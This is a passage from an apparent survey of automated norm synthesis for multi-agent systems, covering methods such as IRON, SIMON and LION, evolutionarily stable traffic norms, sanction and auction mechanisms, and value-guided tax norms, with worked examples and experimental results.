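The designer supplies a hierarchy of terms, in which ambulances, police cars and fire engines are all emergency vehicles. Once all three norms exist and have good scores, IRON replaces them with the merged norm. A fourth norm might tell a car to stop when a fire engine is on its left and a bicycle is in front. Since cars and bicycles are both private vehicles, IRON can combine this with norm 3 into a norm about fire engines on the left and private vehicles in front. The two merged norms have six conditions in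 total, down from twelve in the four original norms.

IRON keeps the original norms on record as inactive, so it can undo a merger. Suppose it has merged norms further, into one that tells a car to stop for any vehicle on its left when there is a car in front and nothing on the right. If stopping for bicycles turns out to be unnecessary, the bicycle cases lower the general norm's score. IRON first splits the norm into one about emergency vehicles and one about private vehicles. It then splits the private-vehicle norm into one about cars and one about bicycles, and drops the one about bicycles. Cars still have to stop for emergency vehicles and other cars.

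### What IRON changed

Morales, López-Sánchez and Marc Esteva published the earlier method, BASE, in 2011. It introduced the basic loop and the use of case-based reasoning to create norms. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by adapting its solution to a similar old one. An expert normally checks the solutions, but BASE and IRON check them against what the agents do afterwards.

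BASE had three weaknesses. It generalised from a single event, so one collision with a car on the left could produce the norm "stop whenever there is a car on your left", whatever was in front or on the right. It also combined effectiveness and necessity into one score. A norm that prohibits a harmless move has high effectiveness, because cars that comply with it are safe, but low necessity, because cars that violate it are safe too. The high effectiveness could make up for the low necessity, and the norm would stay in force and over-regulate. Finally, when a general norm performed badly, BASE removed the whole norm, including the parts that worked.

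IRON keeps the two scores separate, merges norms only when it has evidence for every case, and can remove one case from a general norm. Because of these changes, it requires more computation than BASE.

### How well IRON worked

Morales and colleagues tested IRON on a simulated junction of two roads on a 20 × 20 grid. Three cars entered at each step and drove to random exits, which kept traffic dense and collisions frequent. A norm could refer to the heading of each visible car. This gave six possible terms for each of the three positions, and so 6³ = 216 possible norms and 2²¹⁶ possible normative systems, a number with 66 digits.

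Before each move, a car decided at random whether to comply with the norms, and every car had the same probability of violating them. A run converged, and ended, once the norms had stayed the same for 10,000 steps without any new kind of collision. Otherwise it ended after 50,000 steps. Collisions that followed a violation did not count as new, so cars could still be colliding when a run converged, but only after some car had broken a norm.

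In one run with a violation rate of 0.3, the first collision happened at step 13 and led to the first norm. The first merger came at step 43 and the last change at step 1,375. IRON had considered 41 norms by then, and it ended with five, each of which tells a car to stop:

| Stop if there is | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on the left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| a car on the left and a car in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
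| a car in front and a car on the right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| a car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| a car in front and a car on the right, both heading left | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The fourth norm has a low necessity score because the car in front rarely stops, so driving up behind it rarely causes a crash. IRON kept this norm because the threshold for removal was only 0.2. If the designer had set a higher threshold, IRON would have dropped the norm, which would have shortened the list but allowed occasional rear-end collisions.

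Over 100 runs at each violation rate, IRON converged every time at rates up to 0.4 and in at least 90% of runs at rates up to 0.6. At 0.8 it failed to converge. It can therefore find stable norms even when half of the cars' decisions may break them. *Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario* (Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues) gives the same limit for an earlier version of IRON. BASE converged in every run at a rate of 0.1, but in only 72% of runs at 0.3 and never above 0.4.

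IRON's normative systems were also between 30% and 70% more compact than BASE's, measured by the total number of conditions in their norms. The reduction was 30–40% at low violation rates and largest at medium rates, where IRON averaged 10.5 conditions and BASE 36.2. Part of this larger reduction arises because BASE failed to converge at medium rates and its norms were still changing, so the 30–40% figure is a fairer measure of what better merging achieves.

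The violations in these tests were random, whereas real drivers are more likely to break a norm when they gain from it. The tests also do not show whether the norms are evolutionarily stable, meaning that they would persist among agents that switch to whatever behaviour benefits them most.

### SIMON: merging on partial evidence

If no car ever collides with a fire engine, IRON never creates a norm about fire engines, so it can never merge the norms on ambulances and police cars into one about emergency vehicles. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) introduced SIMON, which can generalise from only two norms that perform well. It finds the most specific term in the hierarchy that covers both cases. For an ambulance and a police car, that term is "emergency vehicle", while for an ambulance and a private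 car it is "any vehicle".

A merged norm may cover cases that have never come up. If stopping for fire engines turns out to be pointless, SIMON has no separate fire-engine norm to switch off, so it creates one to record the poor results, then splits the general norm back into the parts that work.

SIMON has two modes. In *shallow* mode it compares only the norms currently in force. In *deep* mode it also looks for specific cases inside them. Take these two norms, both of which apply when there is a police car in front:

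- Stop if there is an emergency vehicle on the left and a car on the right.
- Stop if there is a fire engine on the left and a police car on the right.

Shallow mode cannot merge the two norms, because "fire engine" is under "emergency vehicle" in the hierarchy, not beside it. Deep mode finds that the first norm covers the case of a fire engine on the left and a car on the right. It merges that case with the second norm to get "stop if there is a fire engine on the left and any vehicle on the right".

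Morales and colleagues ran each method 200 times on the junction, with a violation rate of 0.3. They varied how many of a norm's three conditions SIMON could generalise at once. The table gives approximate figures for a typical run, converted from their percentages, using the setting that gave the shortest norms in each mode.

| Method | Norms in force at the end | Conditions in those norms | Norms created along the way | Steps to converge |
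|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRON | 8.8 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 6,300 |
| SIMON, shallow | 5.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 7,400 |
| SIMON, deep | 5.1 | 7.2 | 35.3 | 7,200 |

In deep mode, SIMON produced about 42% fewer norms than IRON and 61% fewer conditions, but took 14% longer to converge. Its norms scored slightly higher on effectiveness and slightly lower on necessity. Shallow mode did worse when it could generalise all three conditions at once, because it merged norms too broadly and was left with many specific norms it could not easily recombine.

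Deep SIMON's results were also more consistent. IRON ended its 200 runs with 173 different normative systems, so the cars' rules depended heavily on which collisions happened first. Deep SIMON ended with only 30, and reached the same one in 141 of the 200 runs.

### LION: fewer restrictions as well as fewer norms

A short list of norms can still be restrictive. "Give way to any approaching car" is a single norm, but it forbids more than "give way to cars on your left". SIMON measures minimality by the number of norms, whereas Fitoussi and Tennenholtz wanted a law that constrains agents as little as possible.

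Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2015), in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems*, found that SIMON's most common result at the junction had only five norms but 18 specific restrictions. One norm required cars to stop for traffic from the left, and another required them to stop for traffic from the right. When two cars meet at an angle, each can see the other, and one is on the other's left. If the left-hand norm makes one car stop, the right-hand norm doesn't need to stop the other.

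LION, which extends SIMON, looks for pairs of norms like this. It considers situations in which two cars can see each other and a different norm applies to each:

| Relationship between the norms | Both cars comply | Only one complies | Neither complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | No collision | No collision | Collision |
| Complementary | No collision | Collision | Collision |

If two norms are substitutable, LION can drop either one. If they are complementary, it needs both.

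To tell substitutable norms from complementary ones, LION records how often a collision is avoided when both cars comply, when only the first does and when only the second does. It keeps a running average for each case and waits until it has at least 20 observations of each. If the averages stay close, one car's compliance works as well as both cars', and LION treats the norms as substitutable. If compliance by both cars works clearly better, it treats them as complementary. The test doesn't include the case where neither car complies, so LION could also treat two useless norms as substitutable, but their low necessity scores should lead to their removal anyway.

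LION then chooses which of two substitutable norms to drop. If one is complementary to some other norm, LION keeps it. Otherwise, it drops the one whose removal would undo less merging, so it tends to keep norms that are part of very general rules. In the experiments, removing a norm that had been merged once with another carried a penalty of 20 points. If the resulting norm had then been part of a second merger, the penalty was 20 + 200 = 220 points.

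Morales and colleagues ran LION and SIMON 200 times each. They call one normative system *more liberal* than another if it contains only some of the other's specific restrictions and adds none. In 96% of runs, LION's result was more liberal than SIMON's most common one. On average, it had 90% fewer substitutable pairs and 21% fewer specific restrictions, which would reduce the 18 to about 14. It kept all the complementary pairs and prevented collisions about as effectively.

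The extra freedom makes the norms harder to process. LION produced about as many norms as SIMON, but it split general norms to remove restrictions, which left more detailed ones. Morales and colleagues rate LION's norms as 28% less simple. LION also took 28% longer to converge. A designer whose agents have little computing power might reasonably choose SIMON.

### Norms from users' complaints

It is less obvious what counts as a conflict in an on-line community than at the junction, where anyone can see whether two cars have collided. In *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues let the users decide. Their simulated users upload items to three sections, view each other's items and complain about the ones they dislike. An item counts as a conflict if it has at least ten views and the ratio of complaints to views exceeds a threshold, which the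 study gives as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. IRON then prohibits the uploader from posting that kind of content in that section.

Of IRON's two scores, effectiveness and necessity, only necessity can be measured here. If a user uploads no spam, the program cannot distinguish a user who is obeying a norm from one who never meant to upload any. It can measure necessity by checking whether other users complain when someone violates a norm.

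The experiments used ten simulated users. Moderate users uploaded only acceptable items and, when they saw spam, complained about it with a probability called the complaint rate. Spammers uploaded only spam and never complained. Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of population, complaint rate and violation rate.

| Population | Complaint rate at which some runs produced stable norms | Complaint rate at which all runs did | Norms created | Norms in force at the end |
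|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 moderate users, 3 spammers | 25% | 50% | 12 | 3 |
| 5 moderate users, 5 spammers | 38% | Above 42% | 20 | 5 |
| 3 moderate users, 7 spammers | 58% | 65% | 28 | 7 |

When fewer users complain, each has to complain more often. If all ten users view items equally often, each percentage in the first column means that roughly 17–19% of all spam views led to a complaint. So even three of the ten users could get norms made if they complained often enough and nobody opposed them.

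When there were three spammers, IRON first created nine norms, one for each spammer in each section. It then merged them into three, each prohibiting one spammer from uploading spam in any section. These are closer to individual bans than to general rules. A new spammer could upload spam until enough people complained, and IRON would then have to create another norm.

More frequent violations made IRON converge more often, the opposite of their effect at the junction. When seven moderate users complained about 25% of the spam they saw, IRON converged in 23% of runs if spammers violated norms 30% of the time, but in 71% if they violated them 70% of the time. The additional spam led to more complaints, which gave IRON more to learn from.

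Morales and colleagues see the method as a way for users to take part in making rules that site owners usually impose. But their simulated users never complain about acceptable content, and each complaint correctly names the item's category. The experiments therefore do not show what would happen if a group of users complained about opinions they disliked. IRON would not distinguish those complaints from complaints about spam.

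### Several objectives at once

IRON, SIMON and LION are all designed to prevent one kind of conflict. Morales and colleagues point out that a junction also has to keep traffic moving, and that this aim is at odds with making cars stop to prevent collisions. A method that checks only for collisions does not favour norms that cause less delay.

The agents' own objectives may also conflict with a norm. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Riad and Golpayegani, 2021) proposes utility-based norm synthesis (UNS). In this model, agents assess how a suggested norm would affect their objectives before deciding whether to adopt it. According to Alcaraz, UNS creates norms by case-based reasoning, as IRON does, but a utility function based on the objectives of both the system and the agents guides adoption. In IRON's experiments, a car's decision to comply does not depend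 on the car's objectives.

Any such function has to specify how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. If it just adds the objectives, a large gain in traffic flow could hide a small increase in collisions, much as BASE's combined score could hide that a norm was unnecessary. The right weights may also change, for instance when an ambulance arrives. *Run-Time Norms Synthesis in Dynamic Environments with Changing Objectives* (Riad, Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani, 2022) addresses systems whose objectives change while they are running.

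### Learning from real conflicts

All the methods from BASE to LION create a norm only after a conflict has occurred. They then need more conflicts to test it, because they judge whether a norm is necessary by whether violating it leads to conflicts. These conflicts are harmless in a simulator, but on a forum some people see spam before a norm prohibits it. At a real junction, people could be hurt while the program was still learning, and in the sample run IRON was still changing the norms more than a thousand steps after the first collision.

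One way to reduce this problem is to start with norms that already work fairly well. IRON can start from an existing normative system, so a designer could first run IRON in a simulator, then apply the resulting norms on the road and let IRON refine them there. The designer would still rely on the simulator to include the situations that cause real accidents.

DESMON, the last of the five methods in Morales's dissertation, lets the designer set how much information the program needs before it adds a norm. Adding a norm after the first collision may prevent a second one, but the norm might prohibit something harmless. Waiting for more evidence avoids unnecessary norms but allows more collisions.

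A program could also write norms before anything goes wrong. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write one norm that serves a stated management goal in a society of simulated agents. The prompt lists the available roles, places and actions, and what the agents can observe. The norm should include a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a way to appeal. This requires no prior conflict, but the first draft of the norm is based on the model's predictions rather than the agents' past behaviour.

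Learning from conflicts also works only for certain kinds of conflict. Morales and colleagues list several conditions for using IRON:

- The program must be able to recognise a conflict when it sees one.
- The conflict must follow immediately from an action that the program can observe.
- The agent that caused the conflict must be involved in it.
- Only a few agents may be involved in each conflict.
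- Similar conflicts must have similar solutions.
- The number of possible norms must not be too large.

The third condition fails when a driver brakes sharply, makes two cars behind collide and drives off unharmed. IRON would then look for a norm that one of the other two drivers should have followed. The second condition fails when a traffic jam builds up over half an hour. The last condition depends on the number of possible norms. The junction has 216 because each car sees three positions, each with six possible terms. Ten positions would give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, and IRON's computing time grows in proportion to this number.

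### The central observer

The program that creates the norms must monitor every agent's actions. It must also infer what each agent could perceive, because the norms depend on those perceptions. In a traffic system, for example, if the program misses a collision, it creates no norm in response. If it wrongly infers what a driver could see, it prohibits an action in the wrong situation and then scores the norm on cases where the norm should not have applied.

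In return, the agents can be very simple. A car at IRON's junction only has to recognise what is around it and look up whether it may go, whereas norm emergence requires agents that are able and willing to help choose the norms.

Few open systems have a single observer that can see everything. A road authority might install cameras at one junction, but it could not easily follow every car through a city, and companies with competing fleets may not want to share their data. Dividing the work among several observers reduces what each has to see, but an observer with too little information may fail to repair a norm, as happened in some of the tests by Morris-Martin and colleagues.

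## Will self-interested agents follow synthesised norms?

A self-interested agent may gain by breaking even a sound norm. Most of the methods so far assume that agents obey, and in the tests of IRON, cars broke norms at random. If agents instead weigh the consequences, the designer has to find norms they would choose to follow, or change the consequences with sanctions or payments.

### The smallest fine that works

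Suppose two factories share a river and a norm requires each to filter its waste. The table gives their daily profits in thousands of euros, with factory 1's first.

| | Factory 2 filters | Factory 2 dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 filters | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Factory 1 dumps | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both factories earn more if both filter than if both dump. But a factory earns 5 instead of 3 by dumping when the other filters, and 2 instead of 1 by dumping when the other dumps. A factory therefore earns more by breaking the norm, whatever the other factory does.

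A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Without a fine, the only equilibrium is for both factories to dump. With a fine *f* for dumping, a factory whose neighbour filters earns 3 by filtering and 5 − *f* by dumping. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to filter if 3 ≥ 5 − *f*, so the fine must be at least 2, or €2,000 a day. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must be at least €8,000, assuming that the factories care only about their average profit.

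Evolutionary stability applies to a large population in which agents copy whatever works well for others. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, the few who try something else do worse. Let ρ(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from using *x* against an agent that uses *y*. Filtering (F) is stable against dumping (D) if one of these conditions holds:

- ρ(F, F) > ρ(D, F)
- ρ(F, F) = ρ(D, F) and ρ(F, D) > ρ(D, D)

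With a fine of exactly 2, filtering and dumping both earn 3 against a factory that filters. Against one that dumps, filtering earns 1 and dumping earns 2 − 2 = 0, so filtering is stable.

A smaller fine can have a partial effect. If many factories meet in random pairs and a share *p* of them filter, filtering earns 1 + 2*p* on average and dumping earns 2 + 3*p* − *f*. These are equal when *p* = *f* − 1, so a fine of €1,500 leaves half the factories dumping, and a fine of €1,000 or less has no effect.

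These calculations require the designer to know what the factories gain by dumping. If a factory that dumps while the other filters earns 6 rather than the assumed 5, the supposedly sufficient fine of €2,000 also leaves half the factories dumping.

### Letting norms spread among drivers

One way to avoid calculating fines is to look for norms that agents would adopt without them. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, do this with a program that observes simulated cars and repeats the following steps:

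1. When cars collide, describe the situation just before the collision and record it as a game, with a role for each car involved.
2. Write a norm for each combination of roles that might have to stop, and give each norm to an equal share of the cars.
3. Whenever cars meet in that situation again, record how well each combination of norms works, giving recent results more weight.
4. Make norms with above-average results more common and the others rarer.
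5. Stop when the shares have not changed for 30 rounds.

For two cars that meet at a junction, the program generates four norms: never give way (in effect, no norm), give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. A car always obeys the norm it has, so its self-interest affects only which norm it adopts.

A car receives a reward of 1 if it moves on safely, 0.7 if it stops and avoids a collision, and 0 if it collides. The program uses these rewards to calculate each norm's *fitness*, and then updates *F*, the share of cars that hold the norm:

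*F*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*t*) + *F*(*t*) × (fitness of the norm − average fitness)

Morales and colleagues work through a case in which half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A car may be on the left or on the right, and may meet a car with either norm, which makes four cases with a weight of 0.25 each. A car that never gives way gets a reward only if it is on the right and the other car stops for it:

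(0 + 0 + 0 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.25

A car that gives way to the right gets 0.7 in both cases where it is on the left. When it is on the right, it gets 1 if the other car stops and 0 otherwise:

(0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.6

The average fitness is 0.425, so the share of cars that give way rises from 50% to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59%.

### What the drivers settled on

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two crossing roads on a 7 × 7 grid. The norms settled after an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps each. By then the program had identified 64 games, which fall into four groups.

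| Situation | Number of games | Norms that the cars adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars meet and one needs to stop | 12 | Give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| Two cars meet and both need to stop | 7 | Both stop (100%) |
| The car in front might stop | 40 | Stop to keep a safe distance (90%) or drive on (10%) |
| The car in front is stuck in a jam | 5 | Stop (100%) |

(The paper's own table reverses the 90% and 10%, but its text and later results support the figures given here.)

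Giving way to the right and giving way to the left work equally well, so the cars settle on whichever becomes more common early on. Driving on behind a car that might stop has a higher expected reward than the 0.7 for stopping if the chance of a collision is below 30%. A norm can therefore be stable even though it allows some collisions.

The result depends heavily on the reward a car gets for stopping safely. Morales and colleagues varied this reward from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations for each value.

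| Reward for stopping safely | Typical result | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cars never give way | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Cars adopt the best norm in up to 73% of two-car games | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Cars adopt the best norm in all two-car games and up to 90% of one-car games | Up to 93% |
| 1 | Cars always give way and end up standing still | 100% |

Neither the first nor the last result would satisfy a road authority. The program finds norms that suit the drivers, and these achieve the system objective only if the drivers want roughly what the authority wants. Morales and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding sanctions in future work. They suggest policymakers could use the current method to predict whether a population would accept a given set of norms.

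Such a prediction needs a realistic reward for stopping. The program can detect whether a car stops or collides, but the designer has to decide what each outcome is worth to the driver. If the designer sets the reward for stopping at 0.7, but the drivers are in such a hurry that its true value to them is 0.2, the program will predict safer norms than those drivers would adopt.

To test stability, Morales and colleagues started 100 simulations with every car following one of the synthesised normative systems, then introduced cars following random alternatives in each of 400 rounds. The share of cars following the original system sometimes fell temporarily, but that system prevailed in all 100 simulations.

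This test may have been too easy. In the published formula, a norm's fitness depends on how common both it and its opponents' norms are. A norm held by 1% of cars would therefore score far below one held by 99%, even if it gave better results. The standard formula, which the paper also gives, does not have this bias. If the simulations used the published formula, the alternatives had little chance of spreading.

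### Sanctions for agents with known preferences

When the agents' interests conflict with the objective, the designer can use *mechanism design*, the branch of game theory that sets rules so that self-interested choices lead to a desired result. Bulling and Dastani apply it to norms and sanctions in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*.

In the framework, one set of rules defines violations and another attaches sanctions to them. For example, parking without paying counts as a parking violation, which leads to a fine of €50. A sanction changes the facts, so it influences an agent only if the agent's preferences concern those facts. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, each with a numerical value. A goal, such as "the car eventually reaches the station", is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single course of events.

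The designer lists the combinations of preferences the agents might have and states what should happen under each. A set of norms and sanctions succeeds if, under each combination, every Nash equilibrium leads to the desired behaviour.

Bulling and Dastani illustrate this with two agents that each show heads or tails. The outcome can be pictured as two lamps that both light up if the agents show different sides. In one case, agent 1 wants both lamps on at some point, agent 2 wants the second lamp on, and the designer never wants both on. Without norms, the agents show different sides in every equilibrium, so both lamps light up. The designer then adds a rule that makes it a violation for both lamps to be on, and a sanction that switches the first lamp off. In the formal model, this makes it impossible for the agents to show different sides, so they show the same side in every remaining equilibrium.

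Here the "sanction" works much like regimentation. Bulling and Dastani note that their norms can alter any fact the agents care about, which gives the designer almost unlimited power. They suggest limiting the facts that sanctions may change.

Checking whether a given set of norms and sanctions succeeds is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The computer has to establish that *for every* combination of strategies with a bad outcome, *there is* an agent that would gain by changing its strategy. Deciding whether any suitable set exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, because the computer must establish that *there is* a set of norms and sanctions that meets this condition. Computer scientists believe that both problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Bulling and Dastani's longer article, *Norm-based mechanism design*, places its problems at the same two levels of the polynomial hierarchy and adds a programming language for building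 such systems.

Norms that leave the agents with no equilibrium still meet the definition of success, because every equilibrium is then trivially a good one, yet nobody can predict what the agents will do. The guarantee also covers only the preferences on the designer's list. If that list omits drivers who would pay €50 to park near the station, the fine may fail even though the proof is correct.

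### Removing options until an equilibrium appears

Some systems have no equilibrium, so a designer cannot predict how rational agents will behave. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) synthesises norms that create a suitable equilibrium or eliminate unsuitable ones. Each agent has one LTL goal, which it either achieves or does not. The norms have memory, like those of Alechina and colleagues, and use regimentation, which means they can disable some of the agents' actions at each step.

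In Perelli's example, two agents share files through a server. When one uploads data, the other automatically downloads it one step later. Each agent wants to keep receiving data from the other, but the server overloads if both downloads happen at once. Taking turns is an equilibrium that suits everyone. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to upload at every step, but this overloads the server. A norm that stops agent 1 from uploading at odd steps and agent 2 from uploading at even steps removes every equilibrium with an overload.

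The norm does not ensure that any files get shared. If neither agent uploads, neither can gain by starting, because an upload only benefits the other agent. Doing nothing is still an equilibrium, and it never overloads the server. A designer who wants files to be shared has to include that in the objective, and may then need a norm that forces agents to upload.

Perelli proves that a norm can always create an equilibrium if it may disable any action. It can leave each agent only one action at each step, so no agent can switch to another. This is the extreme case of over-regulation. Perelli therefore also considers costs for disabling actions, incurred either once or every time the restriction applies, and looks for norms that keep these costs down.

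If only certain actions may be disabled, finding a norm that allows at least one good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, and finding one under which all equilibria are good is in 3EXPTIME. These bounds are much higher than Bulling and Dastani's, partly because both the norms and the agents' strategies can depend on what has happened before.

The designer has to know each agent's goal. If the designer is wrong about a goal, the agent still cannot take a disabled action, but it may use its remaining actions in ways the designer did not expect.

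A designer can reward agents instead of restricting them. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), the designer has a fixed budget for changing agents' incentives, and each agent wants the highest long-run average payoff. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the problem. *Weak implementation* requires at least one equilibrium to meet the designer's goal. *Strong implementation* requires every equilibrium to meet it and at least one equilibrium to exist. The existence requirement closes the loophole in Bulling and Dastani's definition. Both versions are PSPACE-complete for LTL goals, so they can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. For goals in a simpler fragment of LTL, weak implementation is NP-complete. The 2023 paper also considers the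 agents' welfare, measured by their total payoff or by the payoff of the worst-off agent.

### Adjusting fines when preferences are unknown

A city council seldom knows its drivers' preferences, but it can see how they respond to fines. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz revise the fines while the system runs. Their study of sanctions includes the ring road, with fines for speeding and for driving too close. Their program records which norms drivers obey and whether traffic meets the council's objectives. It uses these records to build a Bayesian network, a model of how likely the objectives are to be met when drivers obey or violate each norm. It then combines the model with an estimate of the drivers' preferences to choose new fines. For instance, if traffic flows best when drivers obey the speed limit but ignore the spacing rule, it makes sense to raise the fine for speeding and lower the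 fine for driving too close.

In the factory example, an inspector who saw half the factories filtering at a fine of €1,500 and three-quarters at €1,750 could infer, without seeing their accounts, that about €2,000 would be enough. A wrong estimate can be corrected, because the next round of data will show that too few agents changed their behaviour. Until it is corrected, the system fails to meet its objectives or agents pay higher fines than necessary. The approach also works less well if preferences change faster than the program can collect data.

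### Buying agents' consent at an auction

Agents have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a restriction if the designer compensates them for whatever cost they report. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, address this with an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents.

The designer describes desirable properties of the system in ATL and assigns a value to each. Each agent has a single private cost, which it incurs for each of its actions that the law bans. The designer knows only how likely each possible cost is, and aims to choose the law with the highest expected profit, meaning its value minus the payments to agents.

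Wu and colleagues describe two agents that write data to a shared storage device, which fails if both write at once. Each ban costs agent 1 10 units and agent 2 15 units. The table shows four of the eight laws they compare, with the profit the designer would make by paying agents exactly their costs.

| Law | Bans | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
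| Neither agent may write while the other has control | 2 | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| Also, agent 2 must write when it has control | 3 | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Also, both agents must write when they have control | 4 | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The last law has the highest value because it ensures that both agents can always get control eventually, but the two-ban law is more profitable.

In the auction, each agent reports a cost *x*. The designer replaces it with a higher *virtual cost*,

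λ(*x*) = *x* + *F*(*x*) / *f*(*x*)

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the cost is at most *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability density at *x*. The designer chooses the law with the highest value after subtracting the virtual cost of every ban. For each ban, the agent receives the highest cost it could have reported without losing that ban.

If each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the virtual cost is twice the reported cost. If both agents are honest, the two-ban law scores 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, which is higher than the 32 for no restrictions and the scores of the other six laws. Agent 1 could have reported a cost of up to 14 before the score fell to 32, so it receives 14. By the same reasoning, agent 2 receives 19. The designer's profit is 90 − 33 = 57, which is 8 less than if the costs were public.

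Lying does not help agent 1. If it reports 13, it still receives 14. If it reports 15, the designer chooses no restrictions and pays nothing. If it reports 5, the designer chooses a different law that bans three of the agent's actions. The agent then receives 27 but bears a cost of 30. Wu and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is always an agent's best strategy, that no honest agent loses by taking part, and that no other auction with these properties gives the designer a higher expected profit.

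Maximising the designer's profit can mean rejecting a good law. If agent 1's true cost were 15 and it reported this honestly, the auction would impose no restrictions, even though the two-ban law would be worth 90 − 30 = 60 after subtracting both agents' real costs. An authority that cares about the agents as well as its budget might prefer a different auction.

Choosing the law is FP^NP-complete, which means that a computer could do it in polynomial time if it had a fast solver for NP-complete problems. Wu and colleagues translate the task into integer linear programming, a standard format for which good commercial solvers exist. They give proofs and worked examples but no experiments, so it is unclear how large a system the method can handle.

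If the auction's designer misjudges how likely the various costs are, the chosen law may be less profitable, but agents usually still have no reason to lie, because the payment rule does not rely on the estimate being right. A bigger problem arises if some bans cost an agent much more than others, since the agent can report only one figure. Wu and colleagues leave more general costs and coalitions of agents for future work.

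The proofs also show only that agents gain by accepting the deal. An agent might still profit by taking a banned action after being paid. The formal model rules this out by deleting banned actions from the system. In practice, the designer would have to block those actions or pay only agents that continue to comply.

### Learning incentives by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can search for incentives without a formal description of what agents want. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a program to choose incentives for agents with hidden traits, such as skills and preferences. One part of the program infers these traits from the agents' behaviour and learns to predict how they would respond to different incentives. Another part uses these simulated responses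 to search for incentives that maximise the agents' total reward, which reduces the need for trials on real agents. In tests on tax policy, team coordination and the placement of facilities, the method earned higher rewards than established reinforcement-learning methods and needed less data. It assumes that each agent's traits stay fixed. If they change, or if the program infers them wrongly, it may choose incentives that work only on the simulated agents. The method also comes with no proof that the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium.

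## How are norms chosen when people hold different values?

A program that searches for norms needs a score to compare them. IRON scores norms by how many collisions occur under them, and the auction for social laws scores them by the designer's profit. Hardly anyone objects to fewer collisions, but people disagree about what a tax or a border check should achieve. Whoever chooses the score for such norms decides, before the search begins, which goal the program pursues.

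*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) treats a norm as a constraint that an agent either meets or breaks, and a value, such as equality or safety, as an objective that conduct can promote to varying degrees. Norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to serve, or may forbid conduct that would serve those values well, so someone has to keep checking the norms against the values.

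### Setting a tax rate by simulation

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) start with norms that have a fixed form but adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine. They then use an optimiser to search for the numbers that best promote a value. They extended the method in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022).

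The designer first translates each value *v* into a function *f*ᵥ that scores any state of the system from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it). The *alignment* of a set of norms *N* with *v* is the expected score of the final state:

Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*ᵥ(final state under *N*)]

A program estimates it by simulating the society many times with the norms in force, scoring the final state of each run and averaging the scores.

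For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. For *n* people with wealth *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and average wealth *x̄*,

GI = Σᵢ,ⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)  and  *f* = 1 − 2 × GI

Suppose three people have 10, 20 and 60 coins. The gaps between them are 10, 40 and 50. The sum counts each gap twice, so it is 200. The Gini index is 200 / (2 × 9 × 30) ≈ 0.37, and the equality score is about 0.26. Now suppose a norm taxes everyone's wealth at the same rate and divides the proceeds equally.

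| Tax rate | Wealth afterwards | Gini index | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 20, 60 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 16, 23, 51 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 20, 25, 45 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 1 |

An optimiser would choose a rate of 100%. The score doesn't account for how people got their wealth, and the simulation doesn't model how they would react to losing it. A designer who finds this result absurd has to cap the rate, add another value or build a better simulation.

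### Equality against fairness

Montes and Sierra's own model has 200 agents with random initial wealth. At each step they pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The system's four norms have twelve parameters in total: a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest; the share of the fund that each fifth receives; the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%); and the fine that an evader pays on top of the tax.

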